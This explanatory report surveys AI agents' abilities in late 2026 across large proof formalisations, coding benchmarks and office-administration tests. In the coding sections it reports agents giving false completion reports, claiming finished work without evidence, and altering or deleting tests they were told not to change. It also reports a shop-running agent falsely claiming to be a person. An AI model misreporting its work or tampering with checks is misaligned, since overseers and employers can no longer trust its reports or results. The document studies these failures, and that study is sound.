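Cursor's experience is consistent with Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), which found that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do much worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no hierarchy.

Communication between agents can still help a great deal on some problems. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no assigned roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, a team matched the success rate of four times as many agents working separately. But separate attempts may be better when computing power is limited or the agents have no clear measure of progress. Much office work has no such measure, so these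 results may not carry over to it.

Dependencies between tasks also limit how much time a team can save. One of FormaTheoria's proofs contains 30,298 statements, and its longest chain has 458 statements that each depend on the one before. If every statement took equally long, unlimited agents could finish at most about 66 times as fast as one agent (30,298 ÷ 458). The measured speed-up from parallel work was 4.2 times. One likely reason is that the system avoids conflicts by making changes one at a time when they could affect the whole proof.

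### Two very large proofs

The largest documented runs are formalisations, which rewrite a mathematical proof so that a computer can check it. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 129 pages long and, like most proofs, leaves out steps that experts consider obvious. A formal version in the programming language Lean has to include them all. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, a mathematician held a five-year grant to produce one.

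Anthropic published a complete version in September 2026. Its first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University that links each statement to the smaller statements it depends on. Any agent could see which unproved statements were ready to work on, and could use another agent's theorem without reading its proof.

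According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people set priorities and occasionally encouraged the agents, but wrote no mathematics and only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. Before trying to prove a statement, the agents usually had other agents check whether it was true, which caught several false statements early. The agents were poor at predicting their own progress. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major theorem, but they finished it that evening.

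*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) repeated the proof with a newer model, 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, and all of them shared Git and an ordinary database. The calendar time fell from 11 days to 28.7 hours, but the new team had a head start because it was given a list of 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas (smaller proved results) from the first run. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

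In October, the company Axiom Math published a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that Axiom's system split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. People did much more in this project than in the Fermat run. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes engineers and mathematicians directing the agents, and reports 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments that needed resolving. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the blueprint that the agents received at the start.

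The table compares these runs with the Codex run and with a project that built a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. Carlini describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The project took two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026).

| Run | Running time | Agents | Human part | Output | Tokens or cost | Main check |
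|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex design tool | 25 hours | 1 | Specification | 30,000 lines | 13 million tokens | Tests run by the agent |
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | Task and test system | 100,000 lines | $20,000 | Tests; it can build Linux |
| Fermat, first proof | 11 days | Dozens | Priorities | 13 million lines | 6 billion output tokens | Lean and two external checkers |
| Fermat, repeat | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | Milestones and 47 lemmas | One-seventh as long | 2 billion output tokens | Lean |
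| Axiom's classification | 24 days | Dozens | Blueprint and direction by staff | 43.1 million lines | – | Lean |

Anthropic does not give the cost of the Fermat runs in these accounts. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens, so the output would cost roughly $240,000 for the first proof and $80,000 for the repeat. Input tokens, at $8 per million, would add to both figures, possibly by a lot, because agents repeatedly reread long prompts.

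### Why a proof checker helps so much

Lean checks every step of a proof, so a mistake on the second day can't pass as a proved theorem and spoil the next nine days of work. Software tests give much weaker protection because they can miss serious faults. Carlini warns that the automatic check must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem.

The task was also unusually stable. Mathematicians had already written the proofs, so the agents had a route to follow, and no customer changed the requirements halfway through. The result didn't have to be tidy either, because untidy code can still pass a proof checker. Anthropic says that most of its proof is not yet in a form that Mathlib, the main shared library for Lean, would accept. That would matter more to a company that has to maintain its software for years. The second proof was much shorter, which also shows that the number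 of lines of code is a poor measure of how much an agent has achieved.

People still have to make sure that the computer is checking the right statement. For the Fermat proof, a separate program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's version. In a smaller case, Abramov, a programmer with little mathematical training, spent a month producing a Lean proof with AI (*How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, 2026). Lean could check the reasoning, but Abramov needed people who knew the field to confirm that the formal statement expressed Conway's conjecture.

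### What showcase runs can tell a buyer

Companies choose which runs to publish, so a published success means little without the number of attempts. If an agent has a 10% chance of finishing a large project and a company tries it on 20 such projects, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The published accounts mention some failures. Anthropic's 11 days and six billion tokens appear to cover only the successful Fermat run, although work from the failed attempts supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding routine generated code. While preparing the repeat, Martin and colleagues had to stop or restart more than half of their 100-agent runs because a shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. They solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. These details are not enough to calculate a success rate for any project in the table.

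The proofs are less likely to be the result of luck, because different teams have now completed several huge formalisations with different harnesses. Nine days after the classification, Axiom released *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which covers a reference work of about 7,500 pages. The design tool and the compiler are single examples, and their checks are less reliable. However, Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, reviewed the compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026).

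A buyer also has to pay for the attempts that fail. If one in four runs like Carlini's succeeded, and each failure cost as much as the success, a working compiler would cost $80,000 instead of $20,000, plus the cost of checking which run worked.

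## How much complex software work can agents finish alone?

Unlike the showcase runs, benchmarks give many models the same tasks and count every result, so they show how often agents fail. They suggest that the best agents of late 2026 can repair most isolated faults, and can sometimes rebuild a program that would take an engineer weeks, if somebody has specified the result exactly. When agents have to work out what to build, they write much of the right code but rarely finish the job. In one simulated software company, the two best models passed about 63% of the tests but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments.

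### Isolated faults and single jobs

Many coding benchmarks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, which gives an agent a real open-source project and a description of a reported fault. The agent solves the task if its patch (a set of changes to the code) makes certain failing tests pass without breaking any that already passed. In September 2025, Scale AI published a harder version, SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks need larger changes, usually across several files, but are judged the same way. The best model at the time solved about 23% of them. By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Mythos Preview solved about 78%, and later models have probably scored higher.

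Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of technical jobs. The agent gets a command line and an instruction, such as to configure a system or train a model, and a program then checks the final state of the computer. A job that is nearly right gets no credit (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*). Mythos Preview scored 82% on version 2.0, and Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 77% on version 2.1 using Alibaba's harness.

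With scores this high, the best-known tests barely distinguish the leading models, according to KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026). Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 points and GPT-6 Astra 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several software benchmarks, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

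Scores are much lower on some tests that are closer to commercial work. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code that the company licensed from other businesses, so the solutions are not on the public internet. The tasks include correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so one unusually hard task can move the score by several points.

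Large products also tend to span several repositories, which are separate collections of code that depend on one another. *CrossSWE* (2026) contains 171 real changes that each require edits to more than one repository. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 58.5% of them on its first attempt. The most common kind of failure, at 44.2%, was a mismatch between repositories, for instance when one sends data in a form that another no longer accepts.

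### Rebuilding a whole program

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests how large a program an agent can write alone by requiring it to rebuild an entire existing program without seeing the source code. The 25 targets include Unix utilities, programming-language interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics. The agent can run the original with any input and observe the output. It also gets the documentation and some sample tests, but no internet access. It can't translate the original piece by piece, so it has to devise the structure of the whole program.

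The new program must exactly match the original's output in hundreds or thousands of tests, and a single failure means that the task is unsolved. Agents never see about a third of the tests, so they can't pass by storing a table of known answers. Epoch AI also scores the code on a separate machine that doesn't contain the original, so the new program can't simply call the old one. In a trial where Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

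Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the full benchmark appeared in mid-2026, but every model failed the most complex programs (The Decoder, *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*). The benchmark's developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), say the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs such as a calendar utility.

The best-documented example is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The attempt failed under the benchmark's own rule, because even the best versions missed one of the 2,001 tests, which involved dates in a rarely used command. Epoch AI still calls the task solved, which is reasonable as a judgment of ability.

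A generous budget partly explains these results. Many software benchmarks stop an agent after $1 to $10 of computing, even on work that would take a person weeks. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. The current leaderboard allows seven days and ten billion tokens per attempt and leaves out the smallest programs, so its scores aren't comparable with the 56% figure.

The targets are mostly open-source programs, and the models have probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code. Agents rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on others with signs of it, so memorisation can't explain all the results, but it may have helped.

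A more important limit for employers is that MirrorCode's tasks are unusually well specified. An agent that is unsure what its program should do can run the original and get a correct answer at once. A company has the same advantage when it rewrites an old system in a newer language, but not when it builds a new product, because nobody yet knows all the right answers.

### Where long runs break down

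MirrorCode gives no credit for partial success, so its scores don't show how far a failed attempt got. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which first appeared in July 2026, scores each part of its 46 tasks separately. Many tasks start with a project that Li and colleagues broke on purpose, such as a faulty mapping program for a robot or a climate-data program that misses extreme events. Only some of the tasks are software engineering in the usual sense. The largest groups involve games or checking images, audio and other media.

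The score for a task is

R = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *r*ₖ is the agent's result on part *k*, from 0 to 1, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that part. An agent that completes three of four equally weighted parts and half of the fourth scores 0.875. That counts as a failure, because the main pass mark is 0.95. Most of the weight is on hidden tests with harder inputs than the agent has seen, such as data with renamed fields or missing values.

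Grok 4.5, the best of 17 models, reached the pass mark on 13 of the 46 tasks (28.3%) and a perfect score on nine. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 passed seven each. The average pass rate across all models was 6.4%. More expensive models did not always do better. GPT-5.4 cost the most, at about $26 per task, and passed one task, while Grok 4.5 cost about $11 per task.

These figures understate what agents could do by December. The 17 models included no Claude model and none from the GPT-6 generation. Li and colleagues had also repeatedly run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the tasks and adjusted them until they were difficult for it, which partly explains the low scores.

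The benchmark is more useful for finding out why runs fail. Of 660 failed runs that Li and colleagues classified, 518 (79%) reached the 90-minute time limit while the agent was still working. In 124 (19%), the agent stopped on its own, and the rest were software errors. The limit is short for tasks meant to be long, but most of the timed-out runs weren't close to succeeding. The timed-out runs had earned only 0.10 to 0.35 of the credit on average, depending on the model. Even at 0.35, an agent working at the same pace would need more than four hours in total to finish. Extra time would surely raise the scores, but it would do little for an agent that keeps repeating the same steps.

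The runs that stopped early are more worrying for anyone who plans to leave an agent unattended. In 14 of them, the agent quit with work unfinished after earning at least 0.75 of the credit. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Across the benchmark, near misses (scores from 0.75 up to the pass mark) outnumbered passes 90 to 50.

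### An assignment in a simulated company

All the tests so far give the agent a description of the task. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), published on 15 November, makes finding the requirements part of the task. It contains 101 development assignments in 101 real open-source projects, covering 11 programming languages. KIberblick gives many of the details.

The agent starts as a new employee with a handoff note of just over 200 words. The simulated company has 26 colleagues, each with specific responsibilities and limited knowledge, along with a project board, documents in several versions, old chats and earlier code changes. The requirements for an assignment are spread over six colleagues on average, and some of the evidence conflicts. The agent has eight hours to ask the right people, resolve the conflicts, write and test the code, and leave a handoff note. In *CoworkerBench*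 (2026), another benchmark with simulated staff, colleagues answer questions that supply enough context, so a vague question may not get a useful answer.

The reference solution to an assignment adds almost 3,000 lines of production code in 60 files on average. Hidden tests check the new behaviour, and an assignment counts as complete only if all of its tests pass. The table shows the results for the three best of eleven models and one comparison in which the agent received all the requirements at the start.

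| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| GPT-6 Astra, given all requirements | almost 79% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

The difference between eight and seven is not meaningful in a sample this small, since the 95% confidence interval for eight successes in 101 runs from about 4% to 15%. The gap between the first two models and the rest is real, though, as none of the others completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent its colleagues no messages, and obtained about 2% of the requirements they held.

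An agent can pass most of the tests and still complete few assignments. If an assignment has six independent parts and the agent gets each one right 63% of the time, its chance of getting all six right is 0.63⁶, or about 6%. With five parts, the chance is about 10%. A completion rate of 8% is therefore roughly what one should expect.

But the same arithmetic doesn't explain Astra's result when it had all the requirements. At 79% per part, it should have completed between 24% and 31% of the assignments, but it still completed eight. The most likely explanation is that some parts are harder than others. Nearly every assignment probably contains something Astra can't build correctly even with clear instructions, and the extra information helped with the easier parts. If so, better specifications will help an agent complete more of an assignment, but not necessarily all of it.

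### What went wrong

Lei et al. traced the runs of Opus 5.5 and found that it sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible for the matter. It still obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because it followed up poorly. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never came back to the question.

In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a particular requirement, the agent knew the requirement but failed to implement it correctly. In 49 runs, the agent stopped before finishing the assignment.

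Opus's handover notes were often wrong. Of the 826 requirements it reported as done, 255 (31%) failed their tests. Agents also altered or deleted test code in 15 of the 94 assignments that prohibited changes to existing tests.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also found false reports of completion when coding agents were asked to build other agents. None of the coding agents came close to meeting the full requirement. Some produced code that looked complete but had little working functionality, and some claimed without evidence to have finished.

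The main weakness of SWE-CoWork is that a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the colleagues. Real colleagues might notice an agent's misunderstanding and volunteer the missing fact, or they might be slower and less helpful. Another model, Astra, classified the agents' behaviour, and the paper describes the links between behaviour and results as exploratory.

The results may also soon be out of date. Claude Fable 5.2 came out five days before the paper and is not among its leading models. In *ORGWorld* (2026), a December benchmark that simulates a day of office work with 15 colleagues, Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days under a similar all-or-nothing rule, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The work is administrative, so the score can't be applied to software, but it does suggest that dealing with simulated colleagues is no longer the main obstacle for the newest model.

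### Is full completion a fair standard?

Strict completion is a poor measure of ability because it scores an agent that rebuilds gotree but fails one of 2,001 tests the same as an agent that does nothing. It is also a harsher standard than most programmers face. Few engineers would deliver 3,000 lines that pass every hidden test before anyone has reviewed them. Companies instead expect a draft, comments and corrections, none of which SWE-CoWork allows.

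For work that nobody will check, however, completion is the right standard. A payment integration that takes the customer's money but fails to record the order may do more harm than having none. Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%*, describes a benchmark from the payments company Stripe in which agents connected software to its service. The average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

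The value of partial work depends on how easily a person can find what is missing. If an agent passes nine tests out of ten and reports the failure, an engineer can go straight to it. If it reports that all ten passed, the engineer has to check them all and may end up reading most of the 3,000 lines. The 31% figure for false completion reports may therefore matter more to an employer than the 8% completion rate. An agent with the same programming skill that reported its failures more accurately would be much more useful.

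### Would the project's maintainers accept the code?

Code that passes every test can still be unfit to use. In a March 2026 study, METR asked four open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench tasks. METR concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the automatic tests. The reviewers objected to poor code quality, changes that broke something else, and some patches that didn't do what was needed. They also rejected about a third of the human patches that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this inconsistency.

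An earlier METR comparison, from August 2025, found an even larger gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. When METR's staff assessed the work as a whole, they judged that none of it was ready to merge into the project. The usual problems were missing tests and documentation or untidy code. The staff estimated that a person would need about half an hour to fix a typical passing attempt, which still saves time if the task would otherwise take several hours.

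Both findings concern old models. The agents in the maintainer study date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and they couldn't revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor would. Models have improved a great deal since, so the rejection rate for agents of late 2026 is probably below half. It is hard to tell from the newer benchmarks how far below, because nearly all of them score code by running tests, which don't detect the untidiness that maintainers object to.

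Untidy code causes problems when somebody has to change it. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) has agents extend the same program repeatedly, and measures how far its structure decays and how much needless code builds up. It found that quality problems accumulate as the changes continue. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* describes a similar experience at the software company HumanLayer, where Horthy's own experiment with unattended agents failed. Horthy has built a business on the view that agents need close human direction, so this account is hardly neutral, but it is consistent with the benchmark's results. A one-off test like MirrorCode can't detect this problem, because nobody has to work on the rebuilt program afterwards.

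### What agents finish and what people still do

Agents can now do most of the programming in a well-described task, including repairing a reported fault, writing a small tool, and rebuilding a medium-sized program whose behaviour is fully known. They can also run long technical experiments. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its writers used more than 20 billion tokens on practical projects. They report that Astra trained models, labelled data, found faults in whole systems and directed 20 to 50 other agents at a time. They also built about a dozen tools for their own use, four of which replaced software they had been paying for.

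These projects suited the agent well. The people who wanted the tools also gave the instructions, so they didn't have to collect requirements from colleagues, and they could accept gaps that a company with paying customers would have to fill. They described one of the larger projects, a replacement for two commercial services that store and publish code, as incomplete but functional.

Establishing the requirements is still the clearest example of work that depends on people. Agents can ask sensible first questions, but they lose track of the answers and of the questions still open, so a person has to maintain the list of requirements and check the agent's work against it. KIberblick advises product managers to put as much as possible in the written task. SWE-CoWork supports this advice only partly, because full requirements raised Astra's test score but did not change its completion rate.

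The results on design are more mixed. MirrorCode shows that an agent can devise a working structure for a program of 16,000 lines, but the evidence from repeated changes suggests that the structure often won't hold up well as the program grows. This hardly matters for a script that a company will use for a month, but an experienced engineer should probably still choose and oversee the structure of a system that has to last ten years.

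Agents' work still needs review because their own reports are unreliable and tests miss too much. Most benchmarks also leave out the work that surrounds every patch. *Loop Engineering* (2026) lists deciding whether a task is ready to start, getting permission for the change, installing it and confirming that the live system works. Longer-running agents have reduced how much code people edit by hand, but according to the paper, people still schedule the work and move it from one stage to the next.

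Some of the tasks that agents do best are in maintenance, because fixing reported faults in existing code is what SWE-bench tests. But each repair can make the next one harder. A team that accepts many patches because they pass the tests may eventually find that neither its engineers nor its agents can change the program safely.

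## How much routine office administration can agents carry out?

Agents can do most short office jobs and a large part of many longer ones, but they often leave a long job incomplete or get a detail wrong. In August 2026, a leading model succeeded 86% of the time on on-screen tasks that take a person about two minutes. On jobs that take a person about an hour and a half, the best full-completion rate on a public leaderboard is 44%. A company can already leave some data entry and routine correspondence to agents if software checks the results. The evidence that an agent can be left in charge of purchasing or accounts for weeks is much weaker.

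### Four kinds of administrative work

Administrative jobs differ in how easily somebody can check the result and in how much harm a mistake does:

- Moving data between systems, such as copying a new supplier's details from a form into the accounting program. Software can compare the two records afterwards.
- Preparing documents and spreadsheets. A program can check a total, but somebody has to read a report to know whether it makes sense.
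- Scheduling and correspondence. Each message takes minutes, but the job may stay open for days while other people reply.
- Transactions under company rules, such as refunds, expense claims and purchase orders. The agent has to apply the rules correctly, and a wrong payment can be expensive to recover.

Many jobs combine several of these. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, includes an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, work out the right amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email changes the task partway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. It then submits the claim through an old reimbursement website.

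### Two ways to operate office software

An agent can operate a program through its programming interface, which accepts structured requests such as "create an invoice with these fields" and returns a structured answer or an error message. It can also use the screen as a person does. In that case, the harness takes a screenshot, the model chooses an action such as clicking at a given position, and the harness carries it out and takes another screenshot.

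Agents can use almost any software through the screen, including old websites that have no programming interface, but for years this worked less well than using a programming interface. Filling in a form takes one request through an interface and perhaps 30 clicks and keystrokes on the screen. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake has a 74% chance of completing those 30 actions correctly. A screenshot also shows only part of a long table, and the screen may change before the agent's click arrives. Even when agents could use both methods, the best 2025 system in OSWorld-MCP completed 49.5% of its tasks within 50 steps.

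Models have since become much better at controlling a screen. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on short tasks done using only the screen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right place on a screen.

Office work can be hard for agents even when they use programming interfaces instead of clicking through screens. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested a mid-sized open model on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks carried out through such interfaces. The model completed none of the office tasks at first, and 16.5% after training on other multi-step professional work. On one Toolathlon task, the untrained version mistook the formulas in a workbook for missing data and discarded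 figures that the report needed. Being better at clicking would not have prevented that error, although the leading models are much stronger than this one.

### Long jobs across several applications

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median human time of about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. It checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and reports both a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint met, and full completion, which requires all of them. Epoch AI's chart of the results uses full completion.

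OpenAI's headline figure for GPT-6 Astra, 72.6%, is a partial score and also covers only the tasks that work without internet access. The table compares it with results from Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the original paper and a list kept by Steel.dev.

| System | Partial score | Full completion | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | Original paper, June 2026 |
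| Claude Opus 5, maximum effort | 77.7% | 44.3% | Leaderboard |
| Claude Opus 5, extra-high effort | 73.1% | 33.3% | Leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 69.6% | 39.3% | Leaderboard |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – | OpenAI, offline tasks only |

Three results in the table have partial scores within about three points of Astra's, and their full-completion rates range from 28% to 39%, so Astra probably fully completed about a third of its tasks. None of these results covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which may well do better.

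Astra took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulation, against about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time is less than half what a person typically needs, but the saving shrinks if somebody then has to look for the missing checkpoint. Simular's agent costs $15.70 per task attempted, or about $56 per task completed once failed attempts are included. That excludes the cost of checking which tasks it completed.

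The agents in the June paper failed because they forgot stated constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or skipped the final check, and rarely because they couldn't operate the software. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and fixing their own errors. In the expense claim, an agent that misses the new email could submit a neatly completed claim for the wrong amount. The separate auditor that Ma and colleagues tested is meant to address some of these weaknesses.

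OSWorld 2.0 is an imperfect measure of clerical work because more than 40% of its tasks concern research, education or creative production, including video editing and music composition. Agents' completion rate on administrative tasks alone could be higher or lower than their overall rate.

### Comparing documents with an expert's work

Checkpoints are a poor way to judge the quality of a letter or report. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses expert comparison instead. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work and produced the finished document, spreadsheet or presentation for each. Other experts then compared the professional's version with a model's, without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

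A score of 50% on GDPval means that the model's work is roughly level with a professional's, not that the model succeeds at half the tasks. The professional's work may itself contain mistakes, and the score doesn't show whether either document was fit to send. An attractive report with one serious error could still win the comparison.

GDPval's original tasks also gave the model a full brief and the files it needed, and asked for one finished product. A clerk often has to find the right files, ask what the manager wants and revise the draft. Few of the occupations it covers are clerical, although the list includes medical secretaries. GDPval is therefore better evidence that agents can draft good documents than that they can handle office administration.

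### What happens as the workload grows

A clerical job may be much harder for an agent when it involves a week's work rather than a morning's. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,050 tasks in seven simulated business environments: finance, field maintenance, social-media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing.

For each task, a generator turns written procedures into pieces of business work and links them. One piece may need the results of two others, several may compete for a limited resource, and an update may invalidate an earlier result, so that the agent has to revise it. A rule-based program then attempts the whole task with the same tools as the agents, and only tasks it can complete go into the benchmark.

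The program's successful run also provides the measure of workload,

*L* = Σ (tokens in tool call *i* + tokens in its result)

where the sum covers every call. The tasks fall into five groups of 210, from about 64,000 tokens to about a million. Agents could make as many tool calls as the program had needed, plus half as many business operations again to allow for mistakes.

Five models attempted every task. In the table, "local goals" is the average share of a task's pieces that an agent completed, and "whole task" is the share of tasks in which the agent got everything right, including the links between pieces.

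| Model | Local goals, 64K | Local goals, 1M | Whole task, 64K | Whole task, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5% | 73.4% | 90.0% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3% | 48.9% | 82.9% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9% | 56.1% | 74.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3% | 21.3% | 78.6% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9% | 34.1% | 51.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 90.4% | 46.8% | 75.5% | 22.3% |

In six of the seven environments, the agents completed more goals on the larger tasks, but the number of required goals grew faster. Many agents also gave up early. At the largest size, 54% of the failed final answers came from agents that had completed less than a quarter of the goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left, compared with 2.4% at the smallest size. An employer could presumably get some of the unfinished work done by setting the harness to keep agents running when they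 try to stop, as programmers do with coding agents.

However, extra attempts helped less on larger tasks. After a failed check, agents fixed the problem within seven further checks in 87.9% of cases at the smallest task size and 73.0% at the largest.

Agents also completed most parts of some jobs without producing a usable result. In the finance environment, GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of the local goals at the largest size but finished none of the tasks. In the social-media environment, agents sometimes ran a script correctly and submitted its exact output, but the next step rejected it, for instance because it relied on the wrong earlier source. The share of such submissions that were rejected rose from 3.4% at the smallest size to 16.5% at the largest.

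Completion rates varied widely by type of business. At the largest size, three of the five models still completed more than half of the documentation tasks. No model completed more than 20% of the finance tasks, and none completed any of the research or manufacturing tasks. In logistics, Grok completed 83.3% and the other four models completed none. An average across office work is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular agent can do a particular company's work.

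These results come from models that were behind the best when the paper appeared in October, and they include no Claude model and nothing from the GPT-6 generation. Token counts also can't be converted into working days. A conventional program solved every task, so a company with stable procedures that can be written down as rules may do better to have an agent write such a program once than to have the agent do the work every month.

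### Dozens of jobs at once

Clerks usually have many tasks open at once. TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace from 2024, combined business applications, programming and messages to colleagues, but it gave agents one task at a time. *CorpGen* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 46 office tasks in a single session lasting hours.

Interleaving jobs creates problems that a single long task doesn't. The agent has to remember the state of every open job, so its context window fills sooner. It can also confuse the jobs: if it is working on both a sales report and an engineering report, an instruction to "update the Q4 spreadsheet" could refer to either. Some jobs have to wait for others, such as a report that needs data from a colleague. And after each step, the agent has to decide which job to work on next, which takes effort away from the work.

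Researchers at Microsoft reported that an agent's completion rate fell from 16.7% with 12 tasks (two completed) to 8.7% with all 46 (four completed). The agent finished more tasks under the heavier load, and a difference in rates this small could easily be due to chance, though the researchers describe the drop as catastrophic. The rates also fell for two other agents, from 8.3% to 4.3% and from 25.0% to 14.1%. That makes a real effect more likely, unless the first 12 tasks were easier.

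CorpGen's remedy is a system of the same name that keeps separate plans for the month, the day and the next action. It runs each complicated operation in its own context window and returns only the result, so details from one job don't get mixed up with another. It also stores notes outside the model and reuses records of successful past work. Reusing those records helped the most. With the same underlying agent, the completion rate on all 46 tasks rose from 4.3% (two tasks) to 15.2% (seven).

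A company could not use an agent that finishes seven of 46 jobs, but the agents tested were weak by the standards of late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2's result in ORGWorld suggests that the best models can now work on several jobs at once, although ORGWorld is a very different test.

### Running a small business for weeks

In the longest public trials of administrative work, agents have run shops. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, ordered from wholesalers, answered customers on Slack, and kept notes on the shop's balances and expected cash flow. Staff of Andon Labs, the AI safety company that set up the trial with Anthropic, restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesalers.

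Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and reordered stock on time, but it lost money. It told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and sold metal cubes below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes, but brought them back within days. It also briefly claimed to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand.

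Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the next phase, after the company switched to newer models and gave Claudius better tools. A customer database recorded orders, the stock system always showed what each item had cost, and payment links let the agent collect money before it ordered anything. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before giving a quote, and considers such procedures among the most useful changes. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling, which may explain some of the improvement.

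Adding an AI manager helped much less. The manager cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. It ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. An agent that approves another agent's payments may provide little protection if both make the same mistakes.

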